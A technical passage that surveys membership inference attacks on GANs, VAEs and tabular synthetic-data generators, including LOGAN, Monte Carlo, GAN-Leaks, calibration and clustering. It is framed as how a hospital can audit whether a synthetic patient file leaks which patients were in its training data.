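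| What the attacker knows | What the attacker trains | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GAN | 40% | 37% |
| 20% of the non-members | Classifier | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| 30% of members and of non-members | Classifier | 50% | 33% |
| 20% of the members | GAN | Nearly 60% | 37% |
| 30% of members and of non-members | GAN | 60% | 58% |

These attacks need fewer samples and take only 13 minutes. Knowing some members improved the attack on face images, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker had to know some members and some non-members to improve.

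On retina scans, the score rose from 22% to 81% when the attacker knew 30% of both the members and the non-members. Part of this gain probably came from a difference between the two groups rather than from the generator. The known members were scans of diseased eyes and the known non-members were mostly scans of healthy ones, so the attacker was in effect training a network to detect the disease. Such a network would rank the members high even without any samples from the target.

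A hospital that runs these variants should remove the known records from the pool before scoring. Otherwise, an attacker who knows 30% of the members and finds 40% of the others would score 58% (30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%), even if knowing those records did not improve the attack.

The variant that uses only known non-members is worth revisiting despite its failure, because it needs only reference data, which are much easier to get than members. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023), in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, trained a very similar classifier to separate a GAN's samples from reference records and used its output as the membership score.

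They also proved that this is the best possible attack under one simple assumption, which is that the generator outputs a training record some of the time and a fresh draw from the population the rest of the time. Let P(x) be the density of record x in the population, T(x) its density in the training set, and β the share of fresh draws. The generator's density is then

G(x) = β P(x) + (1 − β) T(x)

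and dividing by P(x) gives

G(x)/P(x) = β + (1 − β) T(x)/P(x)

The ideal classifier ranks records by G(x)/P(x). As long as β is below 1, this gives the same order as ranking by T(x)/P(x), which is the best ranking for finding members. Real generators don't copy their data so exactly, and Olagoke and colleagues treat the theorem as explaining why the attack beats guessing, not as a guarantee that no better attack exists.

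On GANs trained on genetic data, the strongest version of their attack, which adds distance measurements to the classifier's input, had a true positive rate up to ten times the false positive rate when the latter was low. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was barely above 0.5, consistent with the failure that Hayes and colleagues saw, but at low false positive rates the true positive rate was still two to six times what guessing would give. Hayes and colleagues measured the failed variant by its accuracy over all n records it named as members, which can hide a small group of members that the attack identifies with confidence.

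### How far the results carry over to other generators

The most common objection to the full-model attack, made by both Chen and colleagues and Olagoke and colleagues, is that outsiders rarely get hold of the discriminator. This is a fair criticism of using the 100% scores to estimate what outsiders can do, but it doesn't apply to an internal audit, because the hospital has the discriminator. Developers may also find reasons to keep it. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) proposes using it after training to correct another network's mistaken predictions. In one of the paper's examples, the discriminator had memorised its training images and labelled unseen real ones as fake, so a hospital that adopted the idea could end up routinely using a network that has memorised its patients' data.

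A second doubt is that the training sets were small. The face models trained on 1,323 images for hundreds of epochs, which makes memorisation more likely. Hayes and colleagues report that the full-model attack stayed near 100% whatever the size of the training set, but their datasets were all small. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks against GANs by Leveraging Over-representation Regions*, ran the full-model attack against stronger models, StyleGAN and PGGAN, each trained on 60,000 faces. On a balanced pool, where guessing scores 50%, it reached 55.65% and 51.83% respectively. They had also picked the version of each model with the best image quality, which may have been saved before overfitting was at its worst.

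A large training set and a well-chosen stopping point can remove most of the signal. The hospital has 2,000 patients, far fewer than 60,000. When Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on a GAN trained on 2,048 intensive-care records, the AUC was 1.00.

Training on little data does not always lead to a leak, however. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* tested two versions of MuseGAN, which composes pieces for several instruments. The first trained on 12,992 samples for 20,000 rounds, and the attack averaged 50.36%, about the same as guessing on that pool. The second trained on only 2,639 samples for 200,000 rounds, to force overfitting, and the attack averaged about 11%.

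Only about 10% of the second pool were members, so the 11% is about what guessing would score. Random picks would also produce the 82% overall accuracy on such a pool. The paper presents the 11% as an even worse result than the first and suggests that the overfitted discriminator was too cautious, but the two attacks were about equally useless. It suggests that they failed because the model may not have overfitted much, or because symbolic music may be too repetitive for members to stand out. It does not settle which, and the failure may not carry over to a hospital's tables.

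Chen and colleagues raise a third doubt, about the quality of the generators. They found the face images in *LOGAN* unconvincing and argue that attackers are more likely to target a generator that works well. Hayes and colleagues had observed that attack accuracy and image quality rose together during training, which would make a good generator more exposed, although BEGAN produced good images and leaked much less. Chen and colleagues then attacked a PGGAN that produced better images and was trained on 20,000 faces. The discriminator still gave an AUC of 0.91, while the sample-based attack reached 0.56. Poor image quality therefore does not explain the success of the full-model attack, but the sample-based results from 2017 may overstate how well that attack works.

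### Hu and Pang's attack on over-represented regions

Even if a discriminator gives members and non-members almost the same average score, its scores may still reveal a few members. Hu and Pang designed an attack to find them. It requires the full model and searches for ranges of scores in which members are unusually common, rather than treating the highest scores as a sign of membership.

1. Draw two batches of samples from the target generator and train a substitute GAN on the first. For the substitute, the first batch are members and the second batch are non-members.
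2. Pass both batches through the substitute's discriminator, convert the outputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 100 equal regions.
3. Give each region a score, a/(a + b), where a is the share of all the substitute's members that fall in the region and b is the share of all its non-members.
4. Pass each candidate through the target's own discriminator, find its region and assign it that region's score. Name only the candidates with the very highest scores.

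The attacker needs no real records because the substitute supplies examples whose membership is known. However, the attack relies on the substitute's discriminator having a score distribution similar to that of the target's discriminator.

Over five runs against StyleGAN, an average of 96% of the images the attack flagged were members, but it found only 0.03% of the members. Against PGGAN, the figures were 59% and 0.39%. Each test pool contained 10,000 members, so the attack found about three per run against StyleGAN and 39 against PGGAN. The 96% is therefore based on around 15 correctly flagged images in total, and one or two more mistakes would have changed it noticeably.

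Hu and Pang compare these figures with the precision of *LOGAN*'s full-model attack on the same models, 55.65% and 51.83%. The comparison is uneven because LOGAN had to label 10,000 images as members for each model, while their attack could stop after a handful. LOGAN's few highest-ranked images might have been just as reliable. The hospital can check this on its own GAN by counting the members among the 20 patients the discriminator ranks highest. In a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, 20 random picks would all be members about once in a million tries.

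## Testing by counting nearby samples: the Monte Carlo attack

An attacker who can only draw samples does not have to train a substitute discriminator. Hilprecht and colleagues reasoned that an overfitted generator often produces records close to the ones it trained on, so their Monte Carlo attack counts how many samples land near a candidate record. It works on any generator the attacker can sample from, even if the attacker doesn't know its type.

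### Counting the samples within a radius

The attacker first chooses a way to measure the distance d between two records, and a radius ε. The goal is to estimate the probability that a newly generated record falls within ε of the candidate record x. Neither a GAN nor a VAE provides a formula for this probability, but the attacker can draw n samples, g₁ to gₙ, and use the share that fall inside the radius:

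f(x) = (1/n) × (number of samples gᵢ with d(x, gᵢ) ≤ ε)

Statisticians call estimating from random draws in this way Monte Carlo integration, which gives the attack its name. If 30 of a million synthetic patients lie within the radius around the woman's record, her score is 0.00003.

The simple count gives a near copy of her record the same weight as a sample at the edge of the circle. A second version gives closer samples more weight:

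f(x) = −(1/n) × (sum of log d(x, gᵢ) over the samples with d(x, gᵢ) ≤ ε)

Hilprecht and colleagues take the logarithm of each distance so that a few extreme values don't dominate the sum. They first add a small constant to the distance, because an exact copy has a distance of zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too large, every patient has thousands of samples nearby, and if it is too small, nobody has any. Hilprecht and colleagues tried two rules. The percentile rule sets ε at a fixed percentile of all the distances between candidates and samples. With a million samples, the 1% percentile lets each candidate count 10,000 of them on average. The median rule finds each candidate's distance to its closest sample and takes the median of those distances:

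ε = median over candidates x of (minimum over samples g of d(x, g))

The median rule sets the radius so that half of the candidates have at least one sample inside it and half have none. Only very close samples helped the attacker much, and the median rule worked best. Against a VAE trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it picked the right one of two groups of 100 records nearly every time, while the 0.1% percentile rule did so about 95% of the time and the 1% percentile rule about 60%.

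The following example has four patients and ten samples. The distances from the patients to their closest samples are 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, so the median rule sets ε at 0.40.

| Patient | Closest sample | Samples within 0.40 | Simple count | Log-distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.335 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.331 |
| C | 0.50 | None | 0 | 0 |
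| D | 0.90 | None | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who must pick two of the four records picks A and B under either version, since no other record scores above zero. This is why Hilprecht and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent under the median rule. However, the simple count ranks B first and the log-distance version ranks A first. Accuracy depends only on which records are in the top half, but the true positive rate at a low false positive rate depends on their order, so an auditor who reports that rate should say which version produced it.

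The equivalence also requires a radius below 1. The logarithm of a distance above 1 is positive, so a sample at distance 3 inside a radius of 4 would give a record a lower score than one with no samples nearby. The hospital can avoid this by dividing all distances by ε before taking logarithms.

Under the median rule, the attacker names as members the half of the records whose nearest samples are closest. An attacker who skipped the count and only measured each record's distance to its nearest sample would name the same people. GAN-Leaks works in roughly this way.

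The median rule suits a test pool in which half the records are members. The insurer's list has 2,000 patients among 100,000 people, and the median rule would label 50,000 people as members. An insurer who knows the size of the training set could instead choose the radius at which exactly 2,000 people have a sample nearby.

### Choosing the distance

Hilprecht and colleagues compared three ways to measure the distance between images. The best used principal component analysis (PCA). For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, they kept the 40 directions in which the images vary most and measured the straight-line distance between the reduced images. The second compared histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of an image. The third compared colour histograms.

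On MNIST, the attack with PCA picked the right group in 75% of tests against a GAN and nearly 100% against a VAE. With HOG, it was right in 64% of tests against the GAN and 84% against the VAE. On CIFAR-10, the attack with a colour histogram did no better than guessing, since pictures of ships and aeroplanes can contain the same blues and greys. Hilprecht and colleagues did not report results for raw pixel distances. PCA probably helps because it discards most of the small differences across hundreds of pixels that make all images look about equally far apart.

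Kernel density estimation is an older way to estimate how likely a generator is to produce a record. It places a bell curve on each sample and adds up the curves' heights at the candidate's position. Hilprecht and colleagues found that, on images, an attack based on it did no better than guessing. They show that this attack is a special case of the log-distance version, with an unusual distance and a radius large enough to include every sample. Unless the curves are very narrow, many moderately distant samples can outweigh the few close ones that reveal membership.

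This failure does not carry over to tables. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on synthetic tables made from 48 data sets and ranked them by AUC each time. Kernel density estimation and Monte Carlo performed about equally, with average ranks of 5.84 and 5.96, well behind the best attack at 3.60. Every attack did best on some of the tables, so the hospital has reason to run Monte Carlo even though it is only average overall.

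For tables, auditors usually rescale the numerical columns to a common spread and turn each category into its own column of zeros and ones, as *When Tables Leak* (2025) does for Monte Carlo. That paper reports that kernel density estimation often fails to converge on such columns, and the *Synth-MIA* experiments avoid this by numbering the categories instead. An attacker can learn the scaling from the synthetic file, as *Finding Connections* does, so scaling needs no real data.

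The encoding affects which patients count as close. Two patients who differ only in tumour type are √2, or about 1.41, apart, while two who differ only in age, by one standard deviation, are 1 apart. With a radius of 1.2, a synthetic patient with a different tumour type never counts as a neighbour, even if the rest of the record is identical. The hospital should therefore try several encodings and report the strongest attack.

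Van Breugel and colleagues consider this dependence a basic flaw. In their example, a bump in the generator's distribution looks, on the original scale, too low to suggest membership, but it looks like a peak once the same numbers are converted to logarithms. They also point out that a peak may reflect a common kind of patient. A 68-year-old with the most frequent tumour will have many synthetic neighbours whether or not the hospital trained on her record, and correcting for this requires reference data.

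### Judging groups of records

Hilprecht and colleagues designed set membership inference for regulators. The regulator receives two groups of M records, one from the training set and one from outside it, without knowing which is which.

1. Calculate the attack score of all 2M records.
2. Pick the M records with the highest scores.
3. Accuse the group that contributed more of them, or choose at random if the groups tie.

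This is the same as choosing the group with the higher median score. Hilprecht and colleagues preferred this to comparing averages because a few extreme scores cannot change the result. The regulator needs only part of the training set.

Weak evidence about individual records adds up in this test. Suppose a member has a 60% chance of scoring in the top half and a non-member has a 40% chance, so the attack is right about a single record 60% of the time. Each of the 2M records counts as one vote on which group contains the members. A record in the top half counts for its own group, and a record in the bottom half counts for the other group. The regulator picks the group with more votes. If the votes are independent, the binomial distribution gives the regulator's chance of being right.

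| Records in each group | Attack is right on 60% of single records | Attack is right on 52% of single records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% |
| 25 | 92% | 61% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 71% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

An attack that is almost useless against one patient can therefore detect with near certainty whether a generator was trained on a group of 2,000 patients. This makes the set test a sensitive way for the hospital's audit to detect any leakage from the generator. It does not measure how exposed any one patient is, because the insurer usually has one record per person and does not know which other people share that patient's membership status.

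Set accuracy is also easy to misread as evidence against a developer. The test always picks one of the two groups, so it would pick the suspect group half the time even if the developer never used the suspect data. Hilprecht and colleagues suggest repeating the test with different subsets. Suppose a regulator split 2,000 suspect records into 20 groups of 100 and paired each with 100 new outsiders. If the generator had trained on the suspect records, an attack with 75% set accuracy would pick the suspect group about 15 times. If it had not, the attack would pick the suspect group 15 or more times only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that the suspect records and the outsiders come from the same population.

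The co-membership attack, which trains one network on a whole group of records, also works better with larger groups. Against a GAN trained on 60,000 digits, Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.45 for single images and 0.92 for groups of 64. The 0.92 is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight groups of members and eight of non-members.

### What the attack scored on images

Hilprecht and colleagues trained a GAN and a VAE on random 10% subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. They kept the training sets small to provoke overfitting and drew the non-members from the remaining images. Each test compared 100 members with 100 non-members, using a million generated samples, the median rule and PCA. They ran 100 tests per model type on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 40 on CIFAR-10.

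The full-model attack in the table is LOGAN's discriminator attack for the GANs and the reconstruction attack (described below) for the VAEs. Guessing scores 50% in every column.

| Training data and model | Monte Carlo, single record | Monte Carlo, group of 100 | Full model, single record | Full model, group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GAN | Below 60% | 75% | About 50% | About 50% |
| MNIST, VAE | 60% | Nearly 100% | 70% | 100% |
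| Fashion-MNIST, GAN | 52% | 70% | 52% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VAE | 54% | 90% | 57% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, GAN | 51% | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VAE | 52% | 73% | 99% | 100% |

The voting calculation closely predicts the Monte Carlo set scores from the single-record scores. On Fashion-MNIST, it predicts 68% for the GAN and 89% for the VAE, against measured scores of 70% and 90%. For the CIFAR-10 GAN, it predicts 64%, against a measured 65%. The higher set scores therefore reflect the same leakage as the single-record scores, and the hospital can estimate them from the single-record accuracy without running the set test.

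The Monte Carlo attack beat the discriminator attack on MNIST but lost to it badly on CIFAR-10. Hilprecht and colleagues attribute the loss to the generators, whose CIFAR-10 samples were so blurry that no objects were recognisable. An attack that counts close samples cannot work if no sample comes close to a real image. The CIFAR-10 GAN also trained for 1,000 epochs, compared with 500 for the MNIST GAN, which may have widened the gap by giving its discriminator longer to memorise the training images. A low Monte Carlo score for a poor generator is therefore not evidence that the whole model is safe for the hospital to share.

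Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on five models trained on 20,000 colour photographs of faces. They used PCA with 120 components and the median rule, and the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 against every model. They drew only 20,000 samples, far fewer than a million. They did not try the attack on medical records or location data because its distance measures did not apply directly. The strongest published Monte Carlo results thus come from grey-scale images and small training sets, and are a poor guide to what the hospital will find on its own table.

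With PCA, each attack on MNIST took about seven minutes and cost roughly ten cents on a machine rented at $0.90 an hour.

### Rebuilding records with a VAE's own encoder

The reconstruction attack needs both the encoder and the decoder of a VAE. An overfitted VAE rebuilds its training records more precisely than other records, so the attack measures how well the VAE rebuilds a candidate record.

1. Pass the candidate record x through the encoder to get its distribution over latent codes.
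2. Draw n codes from that distribution, z₁ to zₙ, and pass each through the decoder D.
3. Average the distances between the rebuilt records and x, and put a minus sign in front so that better reconstructions score higher:

f(x) = −(1/n) × (sum of ‖D(zᵢ) − x‖ over the n codes)

The attacker repeats the reconstruction because the codes are random and a single one might give a misleading reconstruction. Hilprecht and colleagues got good results with 300 codes per record, although they used 100,000 or a million in their main tests. The attack compares the record directly with its reconstructions, so it needs no PCA and no search for a radius.

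It beat Monte Carlo against every VAE, and on CIFAR-10 it identified single members with 99% accuracy even though the VAE's samples were blurry. More training data weakened it much less than it weakened Monte Carlo, as did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Against a VAE trained on 20,000 faces, Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.90 with this attack, compared with 0.51 for Monte Carlo.

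Deleting the encoder before sharing a VAE stops this attack, but an attacker with the decoder can try to replace the encoder. Liu and colleagues use an attack network to search for latent codes that reproduce a record, and they note that for a VAE this network closely resembles the encoder.

Hilprecht and colleagues conclude that VAEs overfit more than GANs and recommend GANs as less vulnerable. Liu and colleagues also found VAEs more exposed in general, but in their test on single chest X-rays the attack worked better against the GAN (AUC 0.85) than the VAE (0.68). Van Breugel and colleagues ran DOMIAS, which uses reference data as well as the synthetic records, against several kinds of generator trained on a table of housing data, and found no evidence that VAEs were more vulnerable. A hospital that plans to release a synthetic file should therefore test the models it is considering instead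 of assuming a GAN is safer.

### Clustering the samples of a generator

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, propose an attack for someone with query access but no real data. They assume that a generator that learns its training data well will produce clusters of records where the real clusters are. The attack has four steps.

1. Draw a large number of synthetic records.
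2. Convert them to numbers on a common scale, as for Monte Carlo.
3. Run an algorithm that finds dense clusters and discards isolated records as noise.
4. From each cluster, keep the medoid, which is the most central synthetic record.

An attacker would treat each medoid as a stand-in for nearby real people. To measure the danger, Mustaquim and colleagues then use the real data, which the attacker does not have. For a distance threshold τ, they calculate two figures:

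attack success rate(τ) = share of medoids that have a real record within τ

coverage(τ) = share of real records that have a medoid within τ

They tested six generators on four tables of 1,885 to 48,842 rows, with data about income, bank marketing, telephone customers and drug use. They drew only as many synthetic rows as the real table had, so they did not test the repeated querying described in the attack. They report that at a threshold of 0.1, the generators without privacy protection covered 35–48% of the real records in the income table, compared with less than 10% for the differentially private ones. For GReaT, a generator built on a language model, the median distance from a medoid to the nearest real income record was zero to four decimal places.

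The individual distances contradict some of the reported success rates. In the summary, the success rate of the differentially private PrivBayes generator is below 10% at a threshold of 0.1. But on the income table, at least 90% of its medoids were within 0.052 of a real record, so the rate there must have been at least 90%. The summary rate for GReaT is roughly 45–60%, but all 120 of its medoids on the income table were within 0.069 of a real record, so the rate there was 100%.

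A larger problem is that the experiments do not test membership, because Mustaquim and colleagues trained every generator on the full table and had no non-members for comparison. A medoid at the centre of a dense cluster is an ordinary combination of attributes, so among 48,842 people somebody is likely to match it closely, even if the generator never trained on that person. Any generator that describes the population accurately would therefore score high. Step 3 also discards isolated records, so the test would probably miss the 24-year-old with the rare tumour, who is among the patients most at risk.

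The hospital can turn the method into a real test by calculating coverage separately for members and for its 2,000 held-out patients, who are non-members, with the same medoids and threshold. If the medoids cover 40% of the members and 39% of the non-members, the clusters mostly reflect what cancer patients have in common. If they cover 40% of the members but only 25% of the non-members, the generator has learned something specific to its training set. The hospital can also score each patient by the distance to the nearest medoid, with shorter distances counting as evidence of membership, and calculate the AUC as for any other attack.

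## Testing by searching for the generator's closest output: the GAN-Leaks attacks

The Monte Carlo attack can only use samples that happen to fall near a record. In the GAN-Leaks attacks, designed by Chen and colleagues, the attacker uses whatever access they have to search for the generator's closest imitation of the record, then takes the distance between the two as the score. An overfitted generator should imitate members more closely than non-members, so a small distance suggests that the record is a member.

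### From a density estimate to a distance

Chen and colleagues assume that a record's probability of having been in the training set is proportional to the probability that the generator produces it. They derive the score from this assumption in three steps.

1. As in the Monte Carlo attack, the attacker estimates the generator's probability of producing the record from k samples. Each sample gᵢ contributes an amount that shrinks exponentially with its distance L from the record x:

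P(x) ≈ (1/k) × (sum of exp(−L(x, gᵢ)) over the k samples)

2. The closest sample usually dominates this sum. Four samples at distances 1, 4, 6 and 7 contribute 0.368, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.001, so the nearest supplies about 94% of the total.

3. The attacker therefore keeps only the largest term and takes its logarithm:

log P(x) ≈ −(smallest L(x, gᵢ)) − log k

Since log k is the same for every record, ranking records by estimated density amounts to ranking them by distance to their closest sample.

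Chen and colleagues saw almost no difference when they kept more terms in the sum, but that result depends on the units of distance. Distances of 0.03 and 0.05, for example, contribute 0.97 and 0.95, so the nearest sample no longer dominates and the full sum mostly reflects how typical a record is. Ranking records by their closest sample gives the same order in any unit, so it is the safer choice for an auditor.

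The assumption about membership is the weaker part of the argument because, as with the Monte Carlo attack, a common kind of patient scores high whether or not the hospital trained on her record. Calibration, described below, is meant to correct for this.

### Three ways to find the closest output

An attacker with query access draws k samples from the generator (Chen and colleagues used 20,000) and scores the target record by its distance to the nearest one. Researchers who work with tabular data call this score the distance to closest record, or DCR, and Ward and colleagues include it in their Synth-MIA toolkit as an attack on published files.

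With input access, the attacker searches for the latent code whose output is closest to the record:

z* = the code z that minimises L(x, G(z))

The attacker can see what each code produces but cannot calculate which change to the code would bring the output closer to the target record. Chen and colleagues used Powell's conjugate direction method, which needs only the distance between each output and the record. It changes the code along one direction at a time and finds the best point on that line by trial. After each round, it adds the overall direction the code moved to the directions it searches in the next round.

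This takes many calls to the interface. If the code has 100 numbers and searching along each line takes ten trials, a round needs about 1,000 calls. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, or 10,000 calls for one patient and 40 million for an audit of 4,000 patients. The insurer only wants to know about a few people, so a daily request limit might slow it down but would not necessarily stop it.

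An attacker with access to the generator's weights can trace the error back through the generator to calculate how to adjust all 100 numbers in the code at once. Chen and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimisation method that chooses each step by estimating the curvature of the error from recent steps. It converged faster than the common alternatives Adam and RMSProp, and had no learning rate to tune. They ran up to 1,000 steps from each of two starting points, the average code and the code of the nearest sample, and kept the better result. This search took much less computing than Powell's method.

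Some services accept a picture and return a variation of it, so the attacker does not have to find a way to imitate the picture. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes attacks that repeatedly submit the same picture to a diffusion model and measure how well the output matches it.

### What the distance measures

Chen and colleagues combine three terms, each with its own weight λ:

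L(x, G(z)) = λ₁ ‖x − G(z)‖² + λ₂ LPIPS(x, G(z)) + λ₃ (‖z‖² − dim(z))²

The first term is the squared difference between the record and its imitation, pixel by pixel or column by column. Using this term alone on faces sometimes produced blurred imitations. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the features it extracts, which captures realistic detail.

The last term penalises codes whose squared length is far from 100, which is about what a code of 100 standard Gaussian numbers has. Without it, the search could closely match a patient's image using a code that the hospital's generator would almost never draw, and the match would be weak evidence of what the generator tends to produce.

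When searching latent codes for faces, Chen and colleagues weighted the three terms 1, 0.2 and 0.001. For medical records and location data, they used only the squared difference. The hospital loses little by doing the same, since even on faces the two extra terms raised the weight-access attack's AUC by at most 0.01. The scaling and encoding of the columns matter more, as they do for Monte Carlo.

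### Checking that the search works

If the search stops too early, every record looks badly imitated and the attack fails for reasons unrelated to privacy. Chen and colleagues checked for this by running the search on images the generator had produced, for which a perfect code must exist. The search recovered between 99.25% and 99.89% of them, depending on the GAN, with an error below 0.01.

The search can fail to recover even images that the generator itself produced. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) also searched with L-BFGS in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*. For a PGGAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, the search did not exactly recover any generated image. For another GAN, trained on faces, it acceptably recovered 67% of the generated images at the first attempt and 96% with ten random starts.

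The chest X-ray experiment of Liu and colleagues shows that a poor search can miss substantial leakage. Searching the latent codes directly by gradient descent gave an AUC of 0.50 against the GAN, no better than guessing. A small network trained to find the code gave 0.85 against the same GAN. On handwritten digits the direct search did better than the network, with an AUC of 0.57 against 0.45. The hospital should therefore first run the search on several hundred of its own synthetic patients, adding restarts until the search recovers nearly all of them, and then try more than one search method on the real patients.

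Webster and colleagues used the search to measure overfitting in the generator alone. They compared the median recovery error on training images with the median on unseen images:

gap = (median error on unseen images − median error on training images) / median error on unseen images

The table gives the gap for three generators trained on faces. GLO assigns each training image a fixed latent code and trains the generator to reproduce the image from it. AEGAN combines an encoder and a reconstruction error with a discriminator, and its encoder replaces the search for the closest output.

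| Generator | 1,024 training images | 8,192 training images | 26,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 75.9% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| AEGAN | 26.8% | 16.1% | 1.9% |
| PGGAN | Not trained | Not trained | 2.2% |

Webster and colleagues conclude that overfitting is undetectable in pure GANs but detectable in models trained on a reconstruction error. The table doesn't support ranking models by type, because they could not train good GANs on small sets, and at 26,000 images none of the three models showed a statistically significant gap. The comparison also relies mainly on medians, which would barely move if the generator had memorised only two of the hospital's 2,000 patients. The test is therefore good at detecting widespread memorisation but cannot rule out that a few people are badly exposed.

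### Calibration against a reference generator

Some records are easy to imitate for any generator. A plain face against an empty background gives a small error even if the generator never trained on it, while a face with a hat and an unusual pose gives a large one even if it did. Calibration corrects for this by subtracting the error of a second generator, the reference, which never trained on the record:

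L_cal(x) = L(x, closest output of the target) − L(x, closest output of the reference)

The lower the result, the likelier the record is a member. Four invented patients show the effect.

| Patient | In the training set | Distance, hospital's generator | Distance, reference generator | Calibrated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rare tumour | Yes | 0.80 | 1.30 | −0.50 |
| B, common tumour | Yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
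| C, common tumour | No | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| D, rare tumour | No | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

An attacker who names the two patients with the smallest uncalibrated distances picks B and C, and gets one right. After calibration, the attacker picks A and B. Calibration lowers patient A's distance the most, because other generators imitate a patient like A badly and the hospital's generator does it fairly well. Calibration therefore matters most for the unusual patients an auditor should worry about.

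For tables, a version that Ward and colleagues call DCR-Diff needs less computation. It replaces the reference generator with the real reference records and subtracts the distance to the nearest of them. The formula printed in the Synth-MIA paper is missing a pair of brackets, so it adds the second distance to the first instead of subtracting it. The score should be −(distance to the nearest synthetic record − distance to the nearest reference record).

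### The calibration theorem

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the calibrated distance gives the membership probability:

P(x is a member) ≈ σ(−L_cal(x)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The proof adapts a result about classifiers from *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019). Here ℓ(x, θ) is the distance between x and the closest output of a generator with parameters θ. The target generator has parameters θᵥ and the reference generator has parameters θᵣ.

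1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is a member are the probability of obtaining θᵥ by training with x, divided by the probability of obtaining θᵥ by training without it. In a balanced pool, the prior odds are even and drop out.

2. Suppose that training produces parameters θ with a probability proportional to exp(−sum of ℓ(xⱼ, θ) over the members xⱼ). This follows from the density estimate if the records are independent and no parameters are favoured in advance.

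3. Adding x to the training set multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ(x, θ)). The terms for the other members cancel, and the odds become

exp(−ℓ(x, θᵥ)) / (average of exp(−ℓ(x, θ′)) over models θ′ trained without x)

4. The logarithm of the odds is −ℓ(x, θᵥ) plus a term that depends only on models trained without x. This term is a typical distance for x. It lies between the smallest distance any model could achieve and the mean distance across those models.

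5. If the distribution of trained models is sharply peaked, they all give x about the same distance, so a single reference model is enough to estimate it. The logarithm of the odds is then ℓ(x, θᵣ) − ℓ(x, θᵥ), which is −L_cal(x).

Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that if the typical error were the same for every record, the best attack would apply one threshold to the raw error. The uncalibrated GAN-Leaks attack would therefore be optimal only if all patients were equally hard to imitate.

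The hospital's case doesn't fully meet the assumptions. Its records are not independent if some patients appear more than once. GANs often fail to generate some kinds of record, and these may differ between training runs, so a single reference model may give an erratic distance for a rare patient. Training several reference models and averaging their distances would help, and this takes little compute for a table of 2,000 rows. The theorem also assumes that the reference is the kind of model the hospital would have obtained without x, but a real attacker must often use other data and another architecture.

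The formula's output also can't be used as a probability, because it depends on the scale of the distances. Patient B's calibrated distance of −0.10 gives 52%, but multiplying all distances by ten would give 73%. Sablayrolles and colleagues set this scale with a "temperature", which Chen and colleagues leave out. The auditor should use the calibrated distance to rank patients and measure the error rates on held-out records.

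Sablayrolles and colleagues also conclude that access to a classifier's weights gives no advantage in the optimal attack, because the attack depends only on the loss. This does not extend to generators. An attacker can get a classifier's loss on a record with one query, but finding ℓ(x, θᵥ) requires a search, which works much better with the generator's weights.

### What calibration gained

Calibration improved the attack most with weight access. On generators trained on 20,000 celebrity faces, it raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 against VAEGAN, a hybrid of a VAE and a GAN, and from 0.59 to 0.68 against PGGAN. The AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.64 against WGANGP, a GAN with a more stable training objective, and stayed at 0.55 against DCGAN. Chen and colleagues report a gain of 0.2 against VAEGAN in their text, but the gain in their results table is 0.13. With input access or query access, no gain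 on faces exceeded 0.03.

On medical data, calibration helped even an attacker who had only samples. For WGANGP trained on 2,048 intensive-care records, about the size of the hospital's training set, it raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.84. Each record has 1,071 yes-or-no columns, and a patient with many recorded conditions is probably far from every sample. Calibration corrects for this. Against MedGAN, a GAN built for such records, calibration raised the same attack's AUC only from 0.52 to 0.53.

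Chen and colleagues describe the improvement from calibration as consistent, but there are exceptions. When the attacker had access to the weights of a MedGAN trained on 64 records, calibration lowered the attack's AUC from 0.99 to 0.96. An auditor should report results with and without calibration and base the decision on the higher score.

### Training a network to do the search

Searching separately for each record is slow when there are many records. *An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* replaces the searches with one trained encoder.

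1. Draw 12,800 samples from the generator.
2. Attach a new encoder to the generator and freeze the generator's weights.
3. Train the encoder to find codes from which the generator rebuilds the samples.
4. Pass each candidate through the encoder and the generator, and name the records with the smallest errors as members.

The paper tested this on sets of 64 to 4,096 training images of digits, clothes and faces, and reports about 19% higher accuracy on average than the GAN-Leaks attack with weights. The method also ran faster than GAN-Leaks for more than 512 candidates. For a GAN trained on digits, it did no better than guessing once the training set exceeded about 15,000 images. With 4,000 candidates and 2,000 training records, the hospital is well within the range where the method is worth running.

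The co-membership attack of Liu and colleagues also trains a network, but on the candidates themselves, a group of n records that share one membership status. The network A has two hidden layers of 100 units and turns a record into a latent code. The attacker adjusts A's parameters to minimise the average error over the whole group:

(1/n) × (sum of ‖xᵢ − G(A(xᵢ))‖ over the n records)

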